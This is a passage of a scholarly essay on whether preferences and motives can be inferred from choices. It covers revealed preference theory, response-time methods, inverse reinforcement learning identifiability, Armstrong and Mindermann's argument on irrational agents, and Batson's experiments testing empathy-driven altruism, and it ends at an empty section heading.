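The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices alone cannot reveal preferences, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same choice. Beck illustrates this with an example from Johanna Thoma, a philosopher who nevertheless defends the theory. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will wrongly predict what he does next. A longer record may not correct this kind of error, since the donor at the collecting box could misread the label every time.

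Beliefs affect what a choice reveals about preferences even when the chooser knows exactly what she is doing. In *Private and Public Preferences*, the economist Timur Kuran considers someone who joins a riot against the government. Joining trivially shows that the person would rather riot than not, but it doesn't show that the person wants a new government. The rioter may have joined only because being seen standing aside seemed dangerous.

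The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have examined choices that rest on false beliefs, such as the gambler's belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Suppose that after four heads a man turns down a ticket that pays £11 if the next toss is heads and takes one that pays £10 if it is tails. He is much more likely to be wrong about coins than to value money more when the coin lands tails. If we assume that the coin does not affect how much he values money, his choice reveals a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin see this as a way for economists to study mistakes using choices. It works well for bets because the assumption is so plausible, but we can rarely make an equally safe assumption about what someone giving a gift wanted.

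### A theory that leaves motives out

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argued that economic models are about what people choose, not what goes on in their heads, so evidence about brains or feelings cannot refute them. A reviewer at Econlib (2006) agreed with the principle, since a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complained that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making such evidence irrelevant to economics by definition. Schipper (2009) went further, arguing in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because parts of its theories concern things that no choice could reveal.

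Thoma (2021) gives a more moderate defence in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People act from habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. An economist who treats a preference as a summary of someone's choices can use the same tools to describe all such people, as well as rats and pigeons. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists must describe options as the chooser sees them. Sam chose what he took to be avocado, so an economist must know something about his mind, but not why he wanted avocado.

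Beck objects that if a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, then saying a diner ordered the vegetarian dish because she prefers it just means she ordered it because she ordered it. Beck adds that economists can ignore psychological detail and still treat preferences as states of mind, as long as they define each state by what it does and leave open how the brain produces it.

Beck seems right that economists who want to explain choices need more than a summary of them. But both sides agree that the axioms leave out motives, and this matters more to someone trying to learn why a person gave. Gul, Pesendorfer and Thoma defend revealed preference without claiming that it identifies motives. Thoma does think that a pattern of choices can help us guess at them. If a woman drinks coffee most mornings but tea before an important meeting, we can see that such meetings affect her choice,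 and we may suppose that she wants to steady her nerves. We can suppose this only because we already know what coffee does to people.

### When the same person chooses differently

So far Anna has made each decision once. People often choose differently when they face the same options again, and some may have no stable preference to reveal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) tests whether preferences are stable by comparing two measures of a taste for safety, one based on people's choices between options and the other on what they say an option is worth to them. Random error can make the two measures disagree even if people's preferences never change, so the test is whether they disagree by more than error could explain. In a dataset with both measures for the same people, choices often looked inconsistent with stable preferences once the analysis accounted for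 each person's own valuation.

Even if a person has a stable preference, their choices may not show what it is. Suppose Carol receives the same request from a charity 100 times and gives 60 times. Economists usually model such cases by supposing that the utility of giving minus the utility of refusing varies around an average, and that she gives whenever this difference is positive. Her underlying preference is for giving if the average is positive and for refusing if it is negative. Her 60 gifts show how often the difference was positive, but not how large it was. If it was +1 each time she gave and −4 each time she refused, the average is (60 × 1 − 40 × 4) ÷ 100 = −1, so on this model she prefers to refuse, even though she gave more often than not.

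Most economists avoid this result by assuming that the variation is symmetric, so that large negative differences are no more common than large positive ones. They cannot check this assumption from choices alone. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) replaced it with evidence about how long people take to decide. People generally decide faster when one option is much better than the other. If Carol's refusals came from large differences and her gifts from small ones, her refusals would be much faster than her gifts. If they are not, her 60 gifts do reveal a preference for giving.

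To state the condition exactly, let *p* be the share of occasions on which she gives. Let *G*(*t*) be the fraction of her gifts that she decides on within *t* seconds, and *R*(*t*) the same fraction for her refusals. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that the average favours giving, or at least does not favour refusing, if

(1 − *p*) × *R*(*t*) ≤ *p* × *G*(*t*) for every *t*.

The condition is that, for every time limit, she has made at least as many gifts as refusals within it. If she has made 20 gifts and 15 refusals within two seconds, and gifts are also ahead at every other time limit, the condition holds. If she has made 10 gifts and 30 refusals within two seconds, it fails, and her preference remains unknown. The proof requires that people decide faster as the difference grows, but it doesn't matter how much faster. It also requires that a gift and a refusal take equally long when the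 difference behind them is equally large.

There is good evidence that people are slower when a decision is close. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites many laboratory experiments, as well as field studies of journal editors, who take longer over borderline papers. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) describes an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards in which response times improved predictions.

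But a fast decision need not reflect a strong preference. Benkert and colleagues give the example of choosing between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. Almost everyone takes the dollar at once because the comparison is easy, not because they care much about a dollar. They also warn that some people may decide by instinct and others by thinking it over. Both problems could arise at the collecting box. A woman who gives out of habit may open her purse within a second, and an observer timing her could mistake her speed for a sign that she cares a great deal.

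## What sequences of actions can prove about goals

A revealed-preference test treats each choice as separate, but most choices also affect what a person can do next. A woman who gives money away on Monday has less on Tuesday, and perhaps a better reputation. An observer who follows her choices for months can ask what she is working towards, as well as which options she picks.

### Markov decision processes

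Suppose Dora walks past the hospital's collecting box with her colleagues every morning. Researchers usually describe this kind of situation as a Markov decision process.

| Part of the process | Symbol | In Dora's case |
|---|---|---|
| States | *s* | She has a good name among her colleagues, or a poor one |
| Actions | *a* | She gives, or she keeps her money |
| Transition probabilities | *P* | If she gives, she has a good name the next morning; if she keeps, a poor one |
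| Reward function | *r*(*s*, *a*) | What she wants, as a number for each action in each state |
| Discount factor | β | ½, so a reward tomorrow counts half as much as the same reward today |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. Dora's policy, π, gives the probability π(*a*|*s*) that she takes action *a* in state *s*. If she is rational, her policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

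*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + β*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + β²*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

An observer can predict what Dora will do tomorrow by copying her policy, without knowing her rewards. The rewards become useful when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has hardly varied, so economists could learn little from past behaviour alone about how drivers would respond to a low tax. So they inferred drivers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, and used those preferences to predict what drivers would buy under a lower one.

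### Rewards that fit any behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem of inferring a person's reward function from their policy. The observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the policy, and assumes that the policy is optimal. The paper first describes every reward function that would make a given policy optimal.

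In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition for a policy to be optimal when rewards depend only on the state. In any given state, all actions then earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in where they lead. A policy is optimal exactly when the action it picks in each state leads to future states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to.

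A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because all actions are then equally good. Dora's giving would therefore be optimal even if she wanted nothing. It also stays optimal if we multiply all her rewards by ten or add five to each. Rescaling doesn't change predictions of what Dora would choose, but it matters when someone has to weigh her wishes against a colleague's.

Ng and Russell dealt with the ties by picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the behaviour doesn't support assuming a wide margin, because people often do things they only slightly prefer.

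### Two reasons to give three days in four

People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, although an optimal policy in a Markov decision process normally picks one action in each state. Rawat and Rust explain that economists account for this by assuming the person sees things the observer cannot, such as a headache or an unexpected bill, so her choices look random to the observer even though they aren't. IRL researchers often assume instead that the person gets a small bonus for varying her actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models, suitably scaled, predict exactly the same choice probabilities, so an observer could not tell them apart from any record of states and actions.

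Both lead to noisy rationality. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for an action now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and let λ measure how noisy the person is. Then

π(*a*|*s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ) ÷ the sum of exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/λ) over all the actions *b* she could take.

With two actions, only the difference between their *Q* values matters. If λ is 1 and the *Q* value of giving is higher by 1, Dora gives on 73 per cent of mornings. If it is higher by 2, she gives on 88 per cent. The table shows three reward functions that all make her give on 73 per cent of mornings, whichever state she is in.

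| Reward function | Good name, gives | Good name, keeps | Poor name, gives | Poor name, keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes giving | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She likes having a good name | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The logarithm of her policy | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 |

If she likes giving, she gets a reward of 1 immediately, and tomorrow is equally good whether or not she gives. If she likes having a good name, giving brings no reward today but puts her in a state worth 2 more tomorrow, which the discount factor halves to 1. Giving is better by 1 in both cases.

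Mathematicians get from the first row to the second with a state potential, a number Φ(*s*) for each state. The new reward function is

*r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β × (the expected value of Φ in the next state).

Here Φ is 2 for a good name and 0 for a poor one. The change raises the *Q* value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the differences between the actions' values don't change, and neither does the policy. Engineers call this reward shaping and use it to give a learning machine hints without changing what it should learn to do.

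Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that under noisy rationality these are the only alternatives. We can choose any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce the observed policy. If we set every value to zero, the reward function is λ log π(*a*|*s*), as in the third row. It fits any policy that gives every action some chance, and it describes a person who never needs to look ahead, because the immediate reward for each action alone determines how often they take it.

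Dora's reward function has four numbers, one for each action in each state. Her policy determines only two, the probability of giving when she has a good name and the probability of giving when she has a poor one. Two of the four numbers therefore remain free, however long we watch her.

### Watching the same person somewhere else

Suppose Dora spends a month in another town, where she passes a donation box alone and nothing she does affects her reputation. If she likes giving, she still gives on 73 per cent of mornings. If she only likes having a good reputation, she no longer has a reason to give, and the figure falls to 50 per cent. The two reward functions predicted the same behaviour at home because donating there always brought her a good reputation.

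Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if the same reward function applies in two environments whose transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough, the two policies together identify it, except for a constant added to every reward. Dora's two towns differ enough. Comparing Dora with a more patient colleague who wants the same things and has a discount factor of 0.9 would also work. The colleague would give on 73 per cent of mornings if both women like giving, and on 86 per cent if both like having a good name.

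*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when the method fails. If applying one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward function, that function fits the behaviour in both. A second environment just like the first therefore adds no information. Cao and colleagues add that two environments may differ enough in principle, but so slightly that small errors in estimating the policies cause large errors in the rewards.

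An older solution from economics is to fix the reward for one action in every state in advance. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't exclude any pattern of choices. But it can lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change. If we set the reward for keeping to zero in both of Dora's states, we are left with the first row of the table and predict 73 per cent in the new town, which is wrong if she only wanted a good name.

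Even with the right pair of towns, we cannot learn why Dora likes giving, because concern for the children and a warm glow would both appear as a reward of 1 for the act. To separate them, we would have to include the children's treatment in the states and find a place where her gifts don't affect it, as in Grossman and Levy's experiment.

### How strongly she prefers it

Noisy rationality lets us measure the strength of a preference because it assumes people make small mistakes more often than large ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what can still be inferred about preferences without that assumption. It considers a person still learning what she likes, such as someone trying different kinds of film, and an observer who sees her choices but not how much she enjoys them.

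The first model treats the person as a "no-regret" learner. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not taking the best action from the start, and the model requires only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then easily find her best action by guessing that it is whatever she did last time. In the simplest setting, where her actions don't change her situation, the total loss from acting on those guesses is at most 1 more than her regret.

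The observer cannot find out how much better that action is. Suppose a woman can give to any of three charities and always picks the hospital. Each charity may be worth ⅓ to her, so that she is indifferent and has settled on one, or the hospital may be worth 1 and the others nothing. She acts the same way and has no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that for any method an observer uses, there is a no-regret learner for which the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of choices.

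In their second model, the learner is noisily rational and her estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate, so the observer can infer the rewards from how often she picks each option. If the sum of her errors grows with the square root of the number of choices, the sum of the observer's errors grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error falls towards zero. This requires that she has tried every option at least once and that the observer knows how noisy her choices are. A learner who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the strength of her preferences than one who never does, provided that her mistakes depend on what is at stake.

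### What she believes will happen

The comparison between Dora's two towns also assumes that she knows how each one works. If she wrongly thinks her colleagues will hear what she does in the new town, she may keep giving on 73 per cent of mornings there to protect her reputation.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this kind of problem for AI systems. It simplifies the observer's task by assuming that she can see how well each outcome scores for the system, and that the system picks whatever it expects to score best. But she cannot see the system's world model, which is its beliefs about what causes what.

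In one example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI has learned exactly how patients do on each treatment. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two world models can agree on everything observed so far but differ for these new patients. One implies success rates of 80 per cent for the first treatment and 20 per cent for the second, while the other implies 40 and 80 per cent. The AI could have learned either model, so the observer cannot say which treatment it will choose.

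They also derive an exact test for when an observer can rule an action out. She is more likely to be able to rule one out when the new circumstances were common in the data. If the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, she can't rule out any action. She can predict even less when the AI pursues its own measure of success instead of the one she can see. If she doesn't know how the two measures are related, she can't infer anything from the AI's past behaviour about what it will do in new circumstances.

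### The altruist, the misanthrope and the automaton

Every result so far assumes that people try, at least roughly, to get what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward function into a policy, *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all her reasoning, biases and errors. The paper also assumes that the observer already knows her whole policy, so further observation could not help.

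Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. A person's behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Suppose Dora now gives every morning without fail. Three of the possible explanations correspond to what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs.

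| Dora is | Her rewards | Her planner | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational altruist | 1 for giving, 0 for keeping | Takes the action with the highest reward | Making it easier to give |
| A perfectly anti-rational misanthrope | −1 for giving, 0 for keeping | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Keeping the money from the hospital |
| An indifferent automaton | 0 for everything | Gives, whatever the rewards are | Nothing |

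The first explanation looks sensible for a single choice if we take the reward to stand for concern for the children, but it looks much worse when we apply it to everything Dora does. Armstrong and Mindermann's version rewards her for doing exactly what she does in every state, so it implies that she wanted to misread the label on the box and leave her umbrella on the train.

Taking Dora to another town no longer helps, because the altruist, the misanthrope and the automaton will act alike in every situation we test. Suppose the government cancels out all gifts to the hospital. The altruist stops giving because her money now achieves nothing. The misanthrope has exactly the opposite rewards and always picks what is worst by her own standards, so she stops too. The automaton stops because its planner includes an instruction to stop then.

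A helper who doesn't know Dora's rewards could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann define the helper's regret as the difference between the best possible result under her true rewards and the result the helper gets. They then use Tom Everitt and colleagues' 2017 proof that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the helper has to give or keep Dora's money for her. The worst regret is 2, when the helper gets −1 and could have had 1. If the helper tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whether she strongly wants to give or strongly wants to keep. That is half the worst case, which by the theorem is the best the helper can guarantee.

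This describes the worst reward function rather than a likely one. Few people would put much weight on the possibility that Dora hates sick children and is extraordinarily bad at harming them, but we still need a reason for giving it so little weight.

### Why simplicity is not enough

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest theory does not solve the observer's problem. NeurIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, accepted their paper. In a published report on a draft, one referee advised them to shift emphasis from the regret theorem, which was not new, to this result.

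The complexity of something here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces both Dora's planner and her reward function can also produce her policy, with a little extra code to apply the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. We can build each degenerate pair by adding a few lines to the policy's program, so these pairs are all close to the simplest possible.

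Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about what is a mistake, must be more complex because it has to contain a great deal of detail about bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a shopper has to specify how large this effect is for her and why it differs between products. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since the altruist and the automaton never make a mistake and everything the misanthrope does is a mistake.

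Armstrong and Mindermann call this part a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their argument. They show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but people's behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces everything Dora does may well represent what she wants, what she believes and how she tends to go wrong, since something like that presumably produced her behaviour. In that case the degenerate pairs would be no simpler than the reasonable one, because they all contain her policy. They point out that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. That is some evidence for the conjecture, but nobody has found a short program that reproduces human behaviour either.

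Their argument about opposites does not depend on the conjecture. If a planner and reward function fit Dora's behaviour, the same pair with both signs reversed also fits it. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so even if the true pair were the simplest, a pair that gives Dora exactly the opposite wishes would be almost as simple.

Even a small difference in complexity may be useful. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a theory for every extra bit in its program, so if the two reversals add ten bits, the altruist theory starts out 1,024 times as likely as the misanthrope theory. But a program that looks for the lowest number need not be longer than one that looks for the highest, and which is shorter depends on the programming language.

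Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their theorem depends on the language, and would be false in one designed so that the reasonable pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long. They limit their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, including the reversal of signs, but leave "briefly" to intuition. The same NeurIPS referee objected to this in the draft, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the extra length allowed. A language designed for describing human minds might well make the reasonable pair one of the shortest, but its designer would already need to know what human minds are like, and simplicity was supposed to replace that knowledge.

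Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, since the automaton takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex doesn't help either, because we can use one degenerate pair for some situations and another for the rest.

One objection is that the same argument would make physics impossible, since a physicist could explain the universe by a law that everything happens exactly as it does. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, replies that identical predictions are enough in physics but not when inferring preferences. Engineers would build the same satellites whether they used general relativity or a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Two accounts of what Dora wants can also make identical predictions, but a machine that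 tries to give her what she wants will do opposite things depending on which it adopts. This explains why the choice matters much more for preferences, but it doesn't show that simplicity is a worse guide to the truth about people than about particles.

### Whether the missing assumption is normative

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that facts about what *is* cannot by themselves establish what *ought* to be.

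The comparison is loose. The claim that Dora wants the children treated is about Dora, and it can be true whether or not anyone ought to want it. The assumption that she misreads labels when she is tired is also an ordinary psychological claim, which an eye test could support. Her behaviour at the collecting box may not be enough to confirm these claims, but that doesn't make them normative.

The word fits better when we have to decide whether something is a mistake at all. A reader's comment under the post about angels gives an example. Suppose a man drinks coffee every morning because he can't wake up without it, but would prefer not to need it. We might say that he doesn't really want the coffee, and that a good helper would help him drink less. He has never tried heroin, but if he did, he would probably act as though he wanted more. A machine could conclude that he really wants heroin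 and is making a mistake by avoiding it. Both accounts can fit everything he does. Most of us would reject the second, at least as much because of what we think is good for people as because of how their minds work.

How much of the planner is normative also depends on whether there is a fact about which goals and planner a person has. If Dora's brain contains something that works as a goal and something separate that pursues it, describing them is a task for science. If Dennett is right that there need be no deeper fact about which of two sets of beliefs and desires is correct, an observer who picks one is making a choice that no such fact settles.

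### What psychology can supply

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation. These inherited assumptions may still be fairly accurate, because human beings have similar brains and have always needed to guess what their neighbours wanted. An observer following a principle of charity would start from the same assumptions.

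Knowing what goes on inside a mind can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, but she makes the same call. If we could see how she decides, we might find that she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, or that she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are *below* one half.

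To read it this way, we would have to know which part of her brain represents her chance of winning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong in an online discussion whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless we also had a rule for deriving the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Neuroscience may one day supply part of such a rule. The rule would have to determine, for instance, whether a craving is a preference or an obstacle to one.

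We could also learn the planner from cases where we feel sure of the reward. We could pay Dora for solving puzzles, assume that she wants the money, study her mistakes, and then assume that she makes similar ones when she gives. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated people who moved around small grids with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. They trained a neural network to learn how these people planned. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for some tasks. In another, they gave it no true rewards but started it from the assumption that people plan nearly optimally.

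Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact one lost much more accuracy than learning the planner gained. Both versions also relied on an assumption that could not be inferred from behaviour alone, either that some of the rewards were known or that people are nearly rational.

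In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how wrong an observer's model of a person's planning can be before it misleads the observer. They found that a model that assumes noisy rationality is robust to some errors. For example, a wrong guess about how noisy the person is only rescales the inferred rewards. None of the standard models they studied is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead from one state to another.

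Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume that people never look ahead. An observer who uses such a method sees Dora give on 73 per cent of mornings and concludes that she likes giving. If she instead cares about her reputation, a helper who trusts this conclusion might start sending the hospital anonymous gifts from her account, which would cost her money and do nothing for her reputation.

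## Psychology experiments that try to isolate the motive for helping

An observer who wants to know whether Dora gives for her reputation may have to wait until she moves to another town. A psychologist can instead change the situation in a way that would make people with different motives behave differently. From about 1980, Daniel Batson of the University of Kansas and his colleagues used this method to test whether people ever help out of altruism.

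### Suzie and the concert tickets

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain the method with a story about two co-workers. One morning Suzie, who loves music, pays a lot of attention to Frank, who is plain but well off. Frank wonders whether she likes him or only wants him to take her to a concert at the weekend. Her behaviour fits both explanations, so he cannot tell which is right. After lunch Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks coolly past Frank to invite John. She lost interest in Frank once she could get to the concert without him, so he can be fairly sure that she wanted the concert.

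In experiments on helping, the experimenter thinks of a benefit that people might get from helping, and arranges for some participants to get it without helping. If these participants help much less than the others, the benefit was probably their goal. If they help just as much, they probably had a different goal. This method can only test motives that the experimenter has thought of.

Batson expected to find altruism in people who feel empathy, which he defined as feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need. He distinguished empathy from personal distress, which is feeling upset or alarmed oneself. Many studies had found that people help more when they feel more empathy, but that finding is compatible with egoism. Batson's "empathy-altruism hypothesis" makes the stronger claim that empathy produces an ultimate desire for the other person's well-being.

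### Taking Elaine's place

Hobbes explained his gift of sixpence to an old man by saying that it eased his own pain as well as the man's. In 1981, Batson and four colleagues tested this kind of explanation on 44 students. Each student watched what she thought was a live broadcast of a young woman called Elaine, who received electric shocks at random intervals while attempting a task. The broadcast was actually a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. After two trials, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks. An experimenter then asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place.

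The experimenters varied empathy by giving each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Some students saw answers very like their own, which tends to increase empathy, and others saw very different answers. The experimenters also varied how easily the students could escape, by telling some that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused and telling the rest that they could refuse and leave.

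A student who only wants to stop feeling distressed should leave if she can, however much empathy she feels. But if a student wants Elaine to stop suffering, leaving won't help, because the shocks will continue.

| Empathy | Escape | Prediction if people help to relieve their own distress | Prediction if empathy produces altruism | Share who helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Few help | Few help | 18% |
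| Low | Difficult | Many help | Many help | 64% |
| High | Easy | Few help | Many help | 91% |
| High | Difficult | Many help | Many help | 82% |

The two hypotheses make different predictions only for students who felt high empathy and could easily leave. Ten of the eleven students in that group offered to take the shocks, compared with two of the eleven who felt low empathy and could easily leave.

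These groups are small, and students who thought that Elaine resembled them may have differed from the others in more than empathy, such as by liking her more. But Batson's team found the same pattern when they used other ways to vary how easily participants could escape, and when a different person needed help. In some experiments, they varied empathy by asking participants either to imagine how the person felt or to stay objective.

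The pattern did not hold in a 1983 experiment in which the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful". Even participants who reported a good deal of empathy helped less when they could leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this result as compatible with altruism, since someone can sincerely want to help but want even more to avoid severe pain. That is reasonable, but it makes the altruism hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can explain any failure to help by a stronger selfish desire.

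The psychologists Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein raised a more serious objection. The test assumes that students expected to stop feeling bad once they had left. Hardly anyone would expect to forget their own mother's distress by walking away, and students who felt a lot of empathy for Elaine may also have expected to keep thinking about her. If so, helping was the only way they could relieve their own distress, and both hypotheses predict that they would help.

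In 2009, Eric Stocks and two colleagues tested whether empathy leads people to help only to relieve their own distress. They varied how easy participants thought it would be to forget the person in need. Participants who felt more empathy helped more, even when they expected to forget easily. The encyclopedia concludes that altruism explains behaviour in these situations better than the wish to relieve one's own distress.

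### Avoiding blame and guilt

A student who leaves instead of helping Elaine may avoid seeing her get shocked, but other people may still think badly of the student. To test whether fear of disapproval explains the effect of empathy, Jim Fultz, Batson and three colleagues (1986) gave students two notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. They then gave the students an unexpected chance to spend time with her.

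The experimenters made refusal as private as they could for some of the students. They delivered Janet's notes in a sealed envelope and told each student that nobody else would read them. The student replied in another sealed envelope to a professor who apparently knew nothing about Janet's loneliness, and Janet would hear about the offer only if the student accepted it. The other students knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out if they refused. In both groups, students who had imagined how Janet felt offered her more time than students who had read her notes objectively.

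But a student who doesn't help can still blame herself in private, so in 1988 Batson and colleagues tried to give participants an excuse that they could accept themselves. Participants could take the place of someone who was reacting badly to electric shocks, but only if they first passed a test. The experimenters told some of them that most students passed and others that most failed. Someone who only wants to avoid guilt can volunteer for the difficult test and then not try very hard, which Batson and Shaw call "taking a dive".

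Participants who felt little empathy did worse when they thought the test was difficult than when they thought it was easy, while those who felt a lot of empathy did better. The high-empathy participants seem to have wanted to pass, which they needed to do only if they wanted to take the shocks.

An egoist can reply that a person who deliberately fails a test knows she did, and may feel guilty. Batson and Shaw accept that no excuse would help someone who automatically blames herself whenever she doesn't help, but they doubt that many people are like that. The participants who felt little empathy apparently did accept the excuse, so the egoist also has to claim that empathy gives people a much stricter conscience.

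### Praise, pride and shared joy

People may help because they want to be praised or to feel proud of themselves. Only the person who helps can earn these rewards, and another of the 1988 experiments relied on this fact. Participants expected to be able to save someone from electric shocks without sacrificing anything themselves. Some then learned that they would not have the chance, and some learned that the person would no longer receive shocks.

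If participants had been looking forward to feeling proud, they should have been disappointed to lose their chance to help, even if the other person was now safe, but those who felt a lot of empathy were not. Their mood improved more when the other person escaped the shocks, whether through their help or by chance. This is close to Butler's observation that we are glad when somebody else helps a person we care about.

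Batson's team also looked for evidence of what people thought about while deciding whether to help. Participants heard about a young woman who had lost her parents and was struggling to keep her younger brother and sister from being put up for adoption. While considering whether to help her, they named the ink colours of printed words as fast as they could. People are usually slower to do this when a word relates to something already on their minds. Among participants who felt a lot of empathy, those who were slower on words such as "needy" and "adopt" were more likely to help. Slowness on "proud", "praise" or "guilt" was not associated with more helping.

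This is weaker evidence than the mood experiment, because someone who helps in order to feel proud also has to think about what the young woman needs, and may think more about her needs than about the pride.

In 1989, Kyle Smith and two colleagues suggested that people who feel empathy want to share the other person's joy when things get better. This reward, "empathic joy", also fits the mood experiment, since participants could enjoy the person's relief no matter who or what brought it about.

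Smith and colleagues reasoned that people who want this joy should help only if they expect to learn the outcome. In their experiment, empathy increased helping whether or not participants expected to learn it, which favours altruism. But one of their checks on the procedure had failed, so they regrouped the participants by how much more empathy than distress each had reported. In this second analysis, empathy increased helping only when participants expected to learn the outcome. Batson and Shaw question the measure used for the regrouping, but they also have little confidence in the first result.

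In two of the three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), Batson and five colleagues let participants choose between hearing a second interview with a person in need and hearing an interview with someone else. They told participants that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance that the person's situation would be much better by the second interview. People who want to share in someone's joy should be keenest to hear from her when good news is likely. Participants who felt a lot of empathy chose the second interview more often than the others, but they were not keener when good news was more likely. This makes empathic joy a poor explanation of why they wanted news. The result is weaker evidence about why people help, because participants in these two experiments had no chance to help.

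### Helping to feel better

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and five colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to feel better themselves. On this view, anything else that lifted their mood, such as hearing a good joke, would work just as well.

Cialdini's team reported experiments supporting the idea that people help in order to cheer themselves up, but Batson and Shaw argue that the procedure may have distracted participants from the person in need. They recommend telling some participants that they will soon have an enjoyable experience whether or not they help. Participants who would help only to cheer themselves up then have no reason to make a sacrifice.

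Both sides ran this test, Batson's team twice, once with electric shocks and once with the bereaved young woman. Even when participants expected to cheer up anyway, those who felt a lot of empathy still helped more than the others. Mark Schaller and Cialdini claimed support for their view in 1988, although they admitted that the evidence was weak. The amount of help participants offered fitted their view better, but the result was statistically reliable only in a later analysis that accounted for the time of the semester. The proportion of participants who helped fitted altruism at least as well as it fitted their view.

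Batson and Shaw thought the mood explanation was probably wrong, "but of course we may be the ones who are wrong." The evidence they describe favours altruism over that explanation, but less clearly than the experiments on escape do.

### Feeling at one with another person

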